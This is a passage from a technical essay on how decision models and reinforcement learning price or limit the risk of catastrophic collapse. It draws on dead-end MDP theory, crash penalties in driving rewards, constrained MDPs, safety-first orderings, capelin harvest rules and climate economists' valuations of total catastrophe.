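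Discounting also reduces the penalty for escapes later in a run. At a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, the penalty for an escape in the last ten minutes of the day is only 0.24. Suppose one fire does damage of 0.3 early on before the aircraft contain it, while another does almost none and escapes at the last moment. The first outcome has a much better published score, but the second has a slightly better discounted total, which is what the program maximises. A fire still burning inside the region after 24 hours counts as not having escaped, so a tactic that merely delays its escape until the next day incurs no escape penalty.

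The penalty also doesn't prepare a policy for conditions missing from its training. Çetinkaya and colleagues tested their policies in hotter, drier and windier weather without retraining them. In the Palisades, the average score of the policy trained on both regions fell from 0.973 to 0.380, although the penalty for escape was still 1.

### Dead ends, finite and infinite

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) analyses penalties in problems where a planner tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. A *dead end* is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Because the planner minimises costs, the penalty $D$ is a positive number here.

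If at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from the starting state, the planner can avoid dead ends without a penalty. The theory assumes that a policy that might get stuck has an infinite expected cost, so a policy that is certain to reach the goal is always better. Algorithms that update every state never finish, because the costs of the dead ends keep growing, but those that explore outwards from the starting state can finish, since they stop considering dead ends as the costs there rise.

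Dead ends are often unavoidable, so the planner must choose a penalty for reaching one. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has a ticket to a concert in another city but remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. A regular flight is much cheaper but has a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the better choice.

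A finite penalty can lead to a paradox. Suppose a state has a single available action, which reaches the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and a dead end otherwise. If the action costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$, the state's expected cost is

$$\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon$$

With $D = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the action costs 10.1 and the state has an expected cost of 100.1, while a state from which success is impossible costs 100. The planner therefore ranks certain failure above a 10 per cent chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues say that a larger penalty cannot remove this paradox, because the action's cost in their example rises with $D$. If the action's cost stayed at 10.1, a penalty of 200 would fix the ranking for that state, because its expected cost would be 190.1, which is less than 200. But for any penalty, there can be another state where the action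 costs too much for its chance of success.

They solve this by letting the planner give up. In any state where the expected cost of continuing would be $D$ or more, the planner pays $D$ and stops:

$$J(s) = \min\left\{D,\ \min_a\left[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,J(s')\right]\right\}$$

Here $J(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ and $c(s,a)$ is the cost of an action. Under this rule, no state can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. The rule is equivalent to adding an action that costs $D$ and leads directly to the goal, so ordinary algorithms can solve the problem.

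Giving up makes sense for a concert, because the traveller can stay at home and lose only the ticket. It is harder to interpret for a forest. A company may be able to hand back its licence, but that doesn't determine what happens to the trees. If the model treats giving up as final, it can count a forest with a 10 per cent chance of recovery as a total loss.

People may be unwilling to assign any finite penalty to some outcomes. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries a risk of death. If death has infinite cost, every route has infinite expected cost, so the planner can't use expected cost to rank them. It therefore first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, and uses cost only to choose between policies with the same probability.

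The cost in that second comparison is an average over successful attempts only. To calculate it, the planner adjusts the transition probabilities to

$$\frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}$$

where $P^*(s)$ is the best achievable probability of success from state $s$. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with an 80 per cent chance of success or one with a 40 per cent chance. The overall chance of success is 60 per cent, and two-thirds of successful attempts pass through the better state.

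This rule needs no penalty for collapse, but it gives up any amount of return for the smallest improvement in safety. A forest plan with a 99.01 per cent chance of survival and almost no timber would rank above one with a 99 per cent chance and a large harvest. The simulator would rarely be accurate enough to tell those probabilities apart. The rule can also favour a policy because of an error in the model. If two policies both have a true collapse risk of 1 per cent, but the simulator estimates the risk of one at 0.5 per cent, the planner picks that one regardless of its return.

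### When a finite penalty is large enough

Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty leads to the same policies as an infinite one. For any problem of the type they study, the best policies have the highest possible probability of success once the penalty exceeds some threshold. For example, one action might cost 1 and have a 50 per cent chance of a dead end, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If the penalty for a dead end is $D$, their expected costs are $1 + 0.5D$ and 3, so the safe action is better when $D$ is greater than 4.

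This is compatible with the earlier conclusion that a planner will accept some risk under any finite penalty. The theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, for which planners need to compare only finitely many policies. Among these policies, the highest probability of success exceeds any lower one by at least some fixed amount, so a large enough penalty outweighs whatever a policy can gain by accepting a lower probability.

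Forest policies with continuously adjustable weights may have no such gap. Suppose more intensive cutting raises the expected return by $20\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the resulting probability of collapse, and each collapse incurs a penalty of $D$. The expected return is then highest at $p = 100/D^2$, which is one in 10,000 when $D$ is 1,000 and stays above zero for every finite penalty.

The experiments in the 2012 paper used 21 problems from planning competitions, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to find the threshold but considered it easy to guess by inspecting a problem. They chose a penalty of 500, which gave the same policies as an infinite penalty on all 21 problems. Solving with the finite penalty was at least ten times as fast. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the solution time by a factor of no more than 1.5.

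That speed depended on programs that recognised most dead ends in advance and immediately assigned them the full penalty. With those programs switched off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude because the planner had to raise the cost of a dead end little by little. The planner also calculated expected costs from known transition probabilities. Huge penalties add noise to a search that samples histories from a black-box simulator, so a penalty of 500 million would do much more harm there.

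Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for a sufficient penalty. The score for collapse should be below

$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{T}{C}$$

or below $R_{\min}$ if that is lower. $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step, and $T$ is the longest time that any policy is expected to take to finish. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. If it makes little difference, the penalty must be very large. For policies A and B, treated as single-step choices with rewards of 12 and 10, $C$ is 0.01 and the formula gives −200. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their formula as an exact threshold, but here the exact figure is −188.

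To calculate $C$ and $T$, a planner would need to know how every policy ends, which is impractical for a large problem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest state values found so far. In their small test world, where the agent had to cross a grid without falling into lava, large penalties slowed learning and penalties that were too small left the agent unsafe.

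In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study systems that have no randomness and start in a state from which collapse can be avoided. They prove that for each such system, some finite penalty leads to the best policy among those that avoid collapse. Any larger penalty also works in theory, but they expect very large ones to cause poor exploration and numerical problems in practice. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate.

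Discounting makes the required penalty larger when collapse takes a long time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats collapse as a permanent state with a reward of $-c$ in every later step. Suppose that once collapse has become inevitable, it arrives within $H$ years. Before then, a doomed policy can earn at most $r_{\max}$ a year, while a safe policy earns at least $r_{\min}$ a year for ever. The safe policy is certain to score higher if

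$$c > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With yearly rewards between 0 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.97, the penalty must exceed 8.4 a year if collapse takes up to 20 years, 36 a year if it takes up to 50 years, and 200 a year if it takes up to a century. A forest that can supply steady harvests for decades while it shrinks therefore needs a much larger penalty than one that fails quickly.

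All these results concern the penalty that makes a policy as safe as possible in the model. We can use them without saying how bad collapse is, but only if we assume that safety should come before any amount of ordinary reward.

### Crash rates that published driving rewards would accept

Driving provides some evidence of how well researchers choose penalties, because a crash is much easier to define than the collapse of an industry and can be compared with human crash rates. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers from 2017 to 2020 in detail. For nine, they could estimate the total reward for three trips: one that ends in a crash halfway, one in which the car stays parked and one that arrives safely. The table gives five examples.

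| Driving task | Penalty for a crash | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowded streets | About 2,330 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score than staying parked, including the first three in the table. The usual cause was a steady reward for speed or distance that dwarfed the penalty. The town reward paid 1 for every metre travelled, so half a kilometre of driving more than paid for a crash. On the roundabout, a car earned back the collision penalty in about two tenths of a second. (The paper prints −516 for the crash on crowded streets, but its own formula gives −2,342, which also matches the probability it reports.)

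The other two rewards ranked a parked car above a certain crash but still allowed very frequent crashes. The intersection reward broke even at a success rate of 83 per cent, which Knox and colleagues convert to one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The crowded-streets reward broke even at 96 per cent, or one collision every 1.02 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the crowded-streets one, yet by their rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than it would allow.

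By the same method, the intersection reward's collision penalty would have to be roughly 180,000 instead of 10 to require a crash rate as low as the drunk teenager's, about one per 2,000 kilometres. The penalty was about 18,000 times too small, even though it was ten times the reward of 1 for success.

These calculations depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but the gap is too large for moderate changes to those assumptions to close. One of the nine tasks was a racing game in which crashes are harmless. The trained cars also did not necessarily crash this often, since a policy can drive more safely than its reward requires.

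Knox and colleagues learned how researchers had designed eight of the rewards. In every case, the researchers had changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the program learned to drive acceptably. A reward designed this way can produce good driving in the tests even if its crash penalty is far from any defensible value. If another researcher uses the reward with a better algorithm or a longer training run, the program may learn to crash in ways the reward permits.

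Later researchers have tried more elaborate rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bonuses for every step without a collision and penalties for coming too close to a pedestrian. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that simple collision terms don't capture the complexity of real traffic and proposes a measure of risk based on formal safety rules for vehicles.

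Some recent work still tunes rewards by hand. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a large collision penalty so that avoiding crashes outweighs every other objective, and describes choosing its reward values through "empirical fine-tuning".

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Its collision penalty is a random number between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed. Suppose a parked car scores 0, a car crashes at a speed of 10, and the smaller reward terms don't matter. Driving then scores better than staying parked if fewer than half of trips end in a crash when the random number is 0, or fewer than a fifth when it is 3. The penalty may be randomised to produce varied driving styles for training, in which case nobody chose those crash rates as acceptable. But an algorithm that maximises this reward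 will still choose driving over staying parked whenever the crash rate is below the threshold.

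## Limits on the risk of collapse instead of a price

Modellers who will not say how bad a collapse would be may still be willing to say how much risk of one they would accept. A planner can then look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose probability of collapse stays within a limit, $\delta$:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi(\text{collapse}) \le \delta$$

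Researchers call a problem of this form a *constrained Markov decision process*. In the earlier example, policy A returns 12 unless it collapses, which happens with probability 0.01, and policy B always returns 10. If a collapsed history counts as zero, A's expected return is 11.88. With $\delta = 0.005$, A exceeds the limit. But choosing between A and B with a fair coin meets the limit, with a 0.005 probability of collapse and an expected return of 10.94.

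The value of zero for a collapsed history hardly matters. If selling every tree made a collapsed history worth 40, the even mixture would still be the best choice, as it would be for any value above −188. The limit on the risk of collapse restricts the search, so the modellers can leave a rough default in the reward function.

### How the search finds its own penalty

The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the score with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number $\lambda$ that is never negative:

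$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\left[P_\pi(\text{collapse}) - \delta\right]$$

The term $\lambda\delta$ is the same for every policy. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is therefore an ordinary policy search with a penalty of $\lambda$ for collapse. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts the penalty as it goes. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that runs in rounds:

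1. The search finds the best policy for the current multiplier.
2. The planner runs that policy and measures how far it is from the limit.
3. The multiplier rises if the policy broke the limit and falls if it had room to spare.

For a limit $\delta$ on the risk of collapse, the update to the multiplier $\lambda$ is $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat p - \delta)\}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of histories that collapsed and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose $\eta$ is 1,000 and the multiplier starts at zero. The search picks A, whose risk is 0.005 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 5. This repeats until the multiplier reaches 190, where A scores 11.88 − 1.90 = 9.98 and the search picks B, which scores 10. B never collapses, so the multiplier drops back to 185 and the search picks A again. From then on, the search alternates between the two policies as the multiplier moves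 between 185 and 190, on either side of the break-even penalty of $1.88/0.01 = 188$.

A modeller who refused to set a price for collapse has therefore set one implicitly by choosing $\delta$, and the algorithm can output it. The price also depends on how much the policies can earn. In the earlier example, where riskier cutting raises the expected return by $20\sqrt{p}$, a limit of $\delta$ implies a price of $10/\sqrt{\delta}$, which is 100 for a limit of one in a hundred and 1,000 for one in ten thousand. If timber prices doubled, both figures would double, even if nobody valued the forest differently. A modeller who thinks the loss of a forest has a fixed value should find this odd, but one who regards the limit as a duty, like a legal safety standard, may not mind.

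### Whether a limit is better than a penalty

Even if every limit implies a price, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against starting with the price when training neural networks. They argue that in practice people cannot tell from a penalty what level of risk will result, so they have to find a suitable one by trial and error. In their example, finding a penalty that removed the required half of a network's weights took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. They also argue that a stated limit is easier to hold people to, because anyone can check whether a policy meets it and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

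Some acceptable policies are also never the best choice under any penalty. Suppose a third policy, C, has a collapse risk of 0.005 and an expected return of 10.8. A company that won't choose between policies by coin toss should choose C under a limit of 0.005, since B returns only 10. But A beats C at any penalty below 216, and B beats C at any penalty above 160, so C never comes first. The basic multiplier method doesn't find C either, because it uses a penalty in each round. Ramirez and colleagues show the same effect in a problem with a continuous range of choices, where every fixed penalty leads to one extreme or the other. A multiplier reached the right answer there only when they added a controller that strongly damped its swings.

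To be certain of enforcing the limit, a planner can set the penalty to the largest possible gain from breaking it, divided by the permitted risk. For A and B that is 1.88/0.005, or 376. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a bound of this kind. A penalty this large makes the search too cautious, because it then picks B every time and uses none of the permitted risk.

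### Coin tosses and averages

At a multiplier of exactly 188, A, B and every mixture of them score the same. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that such ties are a general difficulty. Even with the right multiplier, a search may return a policy that breaks the limit or one that is needlessly cautious, because both maximise the score. The best policy can require randomness, which Szepesvári thinks is often hard to get people to accept, since they want decisions that someone can explain and answer for.

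A forest company might well object to a coin toss. The risk of collapse is 0.005 before the toss, but if the coin selects A, the company knowingly runs a policy with twice the permitted risk. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) studies a stricter requirement, that the limit still hold after each step. Mixing a violating action with a safe one then fails, because the limit is still broken whenever the violating action is taken. Under a rule like this, the company would have to choose B.

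Calvo-Fullana and colleagues suggest continuing to update the multiplier while the policy is in use, so that the system switches between policies and meets its limits on average over time. They prove that this works for tasks such as making a robot spend a third of its time in each of two places. Their result is much less reassuring for a forest, because a collapse under policy A is permanent and switching to policy B later can't make up for it.

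Averaging over starting points causes a related problem. If half the simulated histories begin in a forest that cannot collapse, policy A can run in all the others, with a 0.01 risk of collapse in each, and the overall risk is still 0.005. Planners can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each starting forest.

These oddities arise because the limit breaks *independence*, the axiom of decision theory that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse their order. Under the limit, B is better than A, yet an even chance of A or B is better than B for certain. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and conclude that constrained objectives do not always fit the standard account of goals as a single reward to maximise.

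### Putting safety before everything else

The rule that Kolobov and colleagues use when collapse has an infinite cost, which considers cost only to break ties on safety, is a *priority ordering*, or lexicographic ordering. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive it from an axiom they call Safety First. If $o^\dagger$ is the unsafe outcome, and $p$ and $q$ are any gambles over safe outcomes, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

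$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \ \prec\ q$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". However good $p$ is and however small $\varepsilon$ is, any chance of the unsafe outcome makes the gamble worse than the poorest safe one. The axiom conflicts with *continuity*, the assumption that some mixture of the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. Without continuity, one number per outcome is not enough. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, given the other usual axioms, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for ordinary value.

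Unlike limits, priority orderings satisfy the independence axiom. Under mild conditions, there is always a policy without randomness that is best from every starting state, so coin tosses are unnecessary. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning algorithms and proves that they converge to such policies.

The objection to an infinite penalty applies here too. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call a strict ordering too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. The problem is worse in a forest, where almost every decision, down to the route of a logging road, slightly changes the probability of collapse. Two policies would therefore almost never tie on risk, and timber would almost never count. Shakerinava and colleagues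 acknowledge that the method suits only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

### Tolerances and their cost

Wray and colleagues relax the ordering with *slack*, the amount by which a policy may fall short of the best achievable result on the more important objective. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller willing to accept a journey that takes up to 20 per cent longer than the fastest one. A forest planner might consider only policies whose collapse risk is within 0.005 of the lowest achievable, then choose the one with the highest return.

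With policies A and B, the lowest achievable risk is zero, so this tolerance is the same as a limit of 0.005 and implies the same price of 188. The modeller still has to choose a number. The tolerance directly controls the trade-off between the objectives, as *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) notes in a different setting.

Tolerances can also make the planner's choice depend on plans it doesn't choose. Suppose three plans have collapse risks of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, and returns of 10, 11 and 12. If the planner tolerates up to 0.5 percentage points above the lowest achievable risk, it picks the middle plan. If the safest plan turns out to be illegal, the lowest achievable risk rises to 0.4 per cent, so the riskiest plan falls within the tolerance and the planner switches to it.

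Planners who apply a tolerance at every step must keep it very small, because an extra risk of 0.001 a year adds up to nearly 5 per cent over fifty years. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work that ignored the bounds on this tolerance, called slack. Ignoring them forfeits the theoretical guarantees, though the results may still be useful. The paper also found that a popular family of learning methods based on thresholds performed very poorly in most cases.

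### A harvest rule with a 5 per cent limit

Fisheries managers have long worked with such limits. For many stocks, scientists set a *limit reference point*, the total weight of spawning fish below which the stock is likely to produce fewer young. When a stock falls below it, the usual advice is to stop fishing. According to FishSec's *Overview ICES advice on Baltic Sea fishing opportunities* (2025), herring that spawn in spring in the western Baltic are below their limit, and the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advised zero catch for 2026. Boats were already barred from targeting these herring, so the remaining catch came from nets set for other fish.

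Under a rule adopted in 2002, Norway and Russia allow fishing for capelin in the Barents Sea only if there is at least a 95 per cent probability that 200,000 tonnes or more will be left to spawn. Capelin are small fish that die soon after spawning. *Barents Sea Capelin* (Bogstad, Karlson and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists apply the rule. They estimate the maturing stock from an autumn survey, then use a model to project it to 1 April, subtracting natural deaths, capelin eaten by cod and the proposed catch. They run the model many times with different random inputs, and the quota is the largest catch that meets the 95 per cent condition.

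The rule allowed a quota of 196,000 tonnes for 2024. For 2025, the Institute of Marine Research's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Barents Sea capelin in 2025* gave only a 40 per cent chance of meeting the condition even without fishing. For 2026, the median forecast without fishing was 29,000 tonnes and the chance was zero. The advice was to close the fishery in both years, and the institute's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Barents Sea capelin in 2027* (2026) again recommends no catch. Iceland has a similar rule with a threshold of 114,000 tonnes. According to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Capelin Mallotus villosus*, a catch of 197,474 tonnes in the 2025/26 season would meet that rule.

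In October 2026 the Norwegian institute announced in *Tilrår fortsatt fiskestopp for lodde i Barentshavet i 2027* (2026) that a new period of capelin collapse had begun. It noted that there had been three earlier ones since the 1980s and that the stock has a strong tendency to recover quickly. A 5 per cent annual risk is easier to accept for such a stock than for a forest or an industry that would not come back. If each of 18 open seasons carried an independent 5 per cent risk of crossing the limit, there would be a 60 per cent chance of crossing it at least once.

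### Testing the rule in simulation

The two countries' fisheries commission asked scientists whether other versions of the rule would be safe. *Report on evaluation of harvest rules for Barents Sea capelin* (Trochta, Bogstad and colleagues, 2024) tested them with a *management strategy evaluation*, which simulates the managers as well as the fish. One model represents the real stock. The program generates an imperfect survey from it, runs the usual forecast on that survey, sets a quota by the rule, removes the catch, then repeats the process for the next year. The researchers did this for the conditions of 1987 to 2022 with 2,779 sets of parameters.

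They used separate thresholds for the limit reference point and the harvest rule. The limit reference point was 68,000 tonnes, the smallest spawning stock in the years they considered relevant that had still produced above-average numbers of young. They tested whether the risk of falling below it stayed under 5 per cent in years when the fishery was likely to open. The harvest rule uses a larger amount as a buffer, because an error in the forecast model would move the true risk away from 5 per cent.

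| Amount the rule leaves to spawn (tonnes) | Highest risk in any such year, across scenarios | Years above 5%, out of 18, if surveys read 20% too high | Median catch compared with the current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3–13% | 11 | 137% higher |
| 150,000 | 2–10% | 3 | 65% higher |
| 200,000 (current) | 1–8% | 2 | Same |
| 400,000 | Below 5% | 0 | Zero |

All four versions passed when the surveys were accurate. Trochta and colleagues judged 150,000 and 200,000 tonnes to be both reasonably robust and workable for the fishery. The table shows managers how much catch they would give up for the extra safety of the buffer, without anyone having to put a value on a collapse. ICES had earlier rejected versions of the rule that lowered the required probability to 80, 85 or 90 per cent.

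The commission's request also included a guaranteed minimum quota, which would keep some fishing going every year. In the simulations, a minimum of 75,000 tonnes wiped out the stock within seven years in every run, and even 25,000 tonnes wiped it out by the end of nearly half the runs. The capelin results show that a limit protecting an industry can be incompatible with one protecting the stock it depends on. If foresters refuse to value either the end of the industry or the destruction of the ecosystem, and instead limit the risk of both, somebody may still have to decide which limit to relax.

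### Estimating a rare probability

A limit on the risk of collapse removes the need to put a value on collapse, but it makes the choice of policy depend heavily on the model's estimate of how likely collapse is. Even with a perfect simulator, small probabilities take many runs to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy's risk is below 0.005, a planner needs 598 runs without a collapse. If each run took seven hours, as it could with the Oregon wildfire simulator, testing one policy would take 174 days of computing. A limit of one in ten thousand would need about 30,000 runs.

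The multiplier method needs such estimates in every round. Under policy A, the 100 histories in a round will often include no collapses, so the multiplier falls even though the policy breaks the limit. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that multipliers tend to overshoot and oscillate, which makes learning unstable and the resulting policies poor.

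More runs do not help if the model is wrong near collapse, and the capelin work shows how hard that is to avoid. Surveys are least precise for age groups with very few fish. In 2025 the relative error for three-year-old capelin was 42 per cent, but the forecast used a recent average of 29 per cent. The difference can't have mattered much to the advice for 2026, because the forecast was so far below the threshold, but it could matter in a year when the forecast is closer to the threshold.

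The simulation test had a related weakness. Trochta and colleagues generated 4,000 sets of parameters and discarded the 1,221 that left no spawning capelin in at least one year. This was reasonable, since the real stock survived those years. But some of the discarded sets may have been only slightly too pessimistic, and removing them all probably makes the simulated risk of collapse a little too low.

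### When no policy meets the limit

Suppose a damaged forest has a 2 per cent risk of collapse under the most careful policy and a 30 per cent risk under a careless one. A limit of 0.5 per cent rules out both. Szepesvári notes that in the Lagrangian, any policy that breaks a limit is infinitely bad once the multiplier is free to grow. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish the careful policy from the careless one.

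The usual guarantees do not apply when no policy meets every limit with room to spare. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that such a policy exists, and *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) makes the same assumption for limits on a probability. Without one, the multiplier keeps rising. In practice this pushes the search towards the policy with the lowest risk, so the limit acts as a priority ordering with low risk ranked first, but with all the noise of a huge penalty. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warns that a multiplier can also grow very large when the policy takes a long time to meet its limit.

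It is better for the planner to decide in advance what happens when no policy meets the limit. One option is to minimise the risk of collapse until some policy meets the limit, and only then consider return. Another is to accept risks up to a set amount above the lowest achievable. This would let the damaged forest produce some timber at a risk of up to 2.5 per cent, but the accepted risk grows as the forest gets worse.

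The capelin rule avoids the problem because it controls only the catch. If even a catch of zero fails the 95 per cent condition, zero is still the safest quota, so nobody has to compare alternatives. Foresters have no obvious fallback because leaving every tree standing can feed a beetle outbreak. They would have to use the simulator to find the least dangerous policy for a forest that is already close to collapse.

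## How climate economists value total catastrophe

Climate economists compare policies by expected utility, and their models include some chance that warming destroys most of the economy. They therefore have to assign a utility to near-total loss, and they have argued in print since 2009 about what it should be.

### A utility function near zero

Their reward is usually a utility function of *consumption*, the goods and services that people use. The most common form is

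$$U(c) = \frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's, and $\eta$, the coefficient of *relative risk aversion*, measures how much people dislike risking a given share of what they have. When $\eta = 2$, this simplifies to $U = -1/c$. Consumption of 1 then has a utility of −1, consumption of 0.01 has −100 and consumption of 0.0001 has −10,000. There is no lower limit as $c$ approaches zero.

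Economists choose $\eta$ to fit behaviour at ordinary incomes. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, puts the range in macroeconomics and finance at 1.5 to 4, and attributes the function's popularity largely to its convenient algebra. For modest losses, the choice hardly matters. A 10 per cent cut in consumption lowers utility by 0.108 if $\eta$ is 1.5, by 0.111 if it is 2 and by 0.124 if it is 4. But a 99 per cent cut lowers utility by 18 if $\eta$ is 1.5, by 99 if it is 2 and by 333,333 if it is 4. Data on modest losses can't show which of these figures is right, but the formula still produces one.

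### Weitzman's argument

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) combined this kind of utility function with uncertainty about how far the planet could warm. The result is known as the *dismal theorem*.

Weitzman's example begins with *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He estimated from 22 published studies that there is roughly a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds 7°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost. Sensitivity is $1.2/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the strength of such feedbacks, so a small increase in $g$ raises sensitivity a lot when $g$ is near 1. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to $g = 0.83$, and adding 0.067 for the extra gases raises it to 11.5°C. Weitzman settled on a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming within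 about two centuries, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He described these figures as extremely crude.

Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width economists have to estimate from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with *fat tails*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. More observations make the tails thinner but never remove them. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. It eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

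A simplified example shows the same thing for utility. Let $U = -1/c$, where $c$ is consumption, and suppose the probability that consumption falls to $10^{-m}$ of today's level is $0.01/m^4$, so that a fall to a tenth has a 1 per cent chance.

| Consumption left | Probability | Contribution to expected utility | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.063% | −0.06 | −0.16 |
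| 0.001 | 0.012% | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0039% | −0.39 | −0.68 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0016% | −1.60 | −2.28 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | −7.72 | −9.99 |

An economist who ignores outcomes below 1 per cent of today's consumption gets a total of −0.16, while one who includes outcomes down to a millionth gets about −10, and the total keeps falling as the cut-off is lowered further. If each row were instead 20 times less likely than the one above, the contributions would halve each time and the total would never go below −0.2, so any low enough cut-off would give nearly the same total.

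Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything to reduce the risk. Weitzman did not recommend that. He complained that economists were cutting off the tail at arbitrary points, and that their results might depend on which points they chose.

### A floor tied to the value of civilisation

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor, $D$, below which society counts as dead. For $\eta = 2$, his utility function is

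$$U(c) = \frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{c} \quad \text{for } c \ge D, \qquad U(c) = 0 \quad \text{for } c < D$$

Weitzman derived the floor from the value of a statistical life. If someone wants $1,000 to accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death, the value of their statistical life is $10 million. He took this value to be typically about 100 times a person's annual consumption. The floor is $D = 1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is this multiple, so it is about 0.01. He thought $\lambda$ should be much higher for civilisation or for life on Earth. If $\lambda$ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.001.

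This choice has a large effect on policy. Weitzman calculated that with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, society would give up 83 per cent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. Today's utility is then 1,000, so the risk lowers expected utility by 5 units, and $-1/c$ drops by the same amount when consumption falls to a sixth of today's level. By the same method, society would give up 33 per cent if $\lambda$ were 100 and 98 per cent if it were 10,000.

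$D$ is calculated from $\lambda$, not from evidence about how little people can live on, although it looks like a subsistence level. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from people who face small risks of their own death while the rest of society carries on, so they provide little guidance on how to value the death of everyone. Weitzman admitted that his method might seem artificial, but thought the alternatives were worse.

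### Whether extinction can be infinitely bad

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, rejects the premise that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the usual utility function, society should pay even if the probability of impact is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Nordhaus thinks societies tolerate such tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so near-zero consumption should be extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's floor also makes the loss finite, so he and Nordhaus disagree about how much the answer still depends on its size.

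Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, raise the more basic objection that gambles with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with the axioms that justify using expected utility. If a plan's expected utility is minus infinity, a one-in-a-billion chance of having to follow it also has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory can't distinguish that chance from certainty. This violates continuity, the axiom that a strict Safety First ordering deliberately gives up. Arrow and Priebsch keep the axioms and propose utility functions with both upper and lower bounds.

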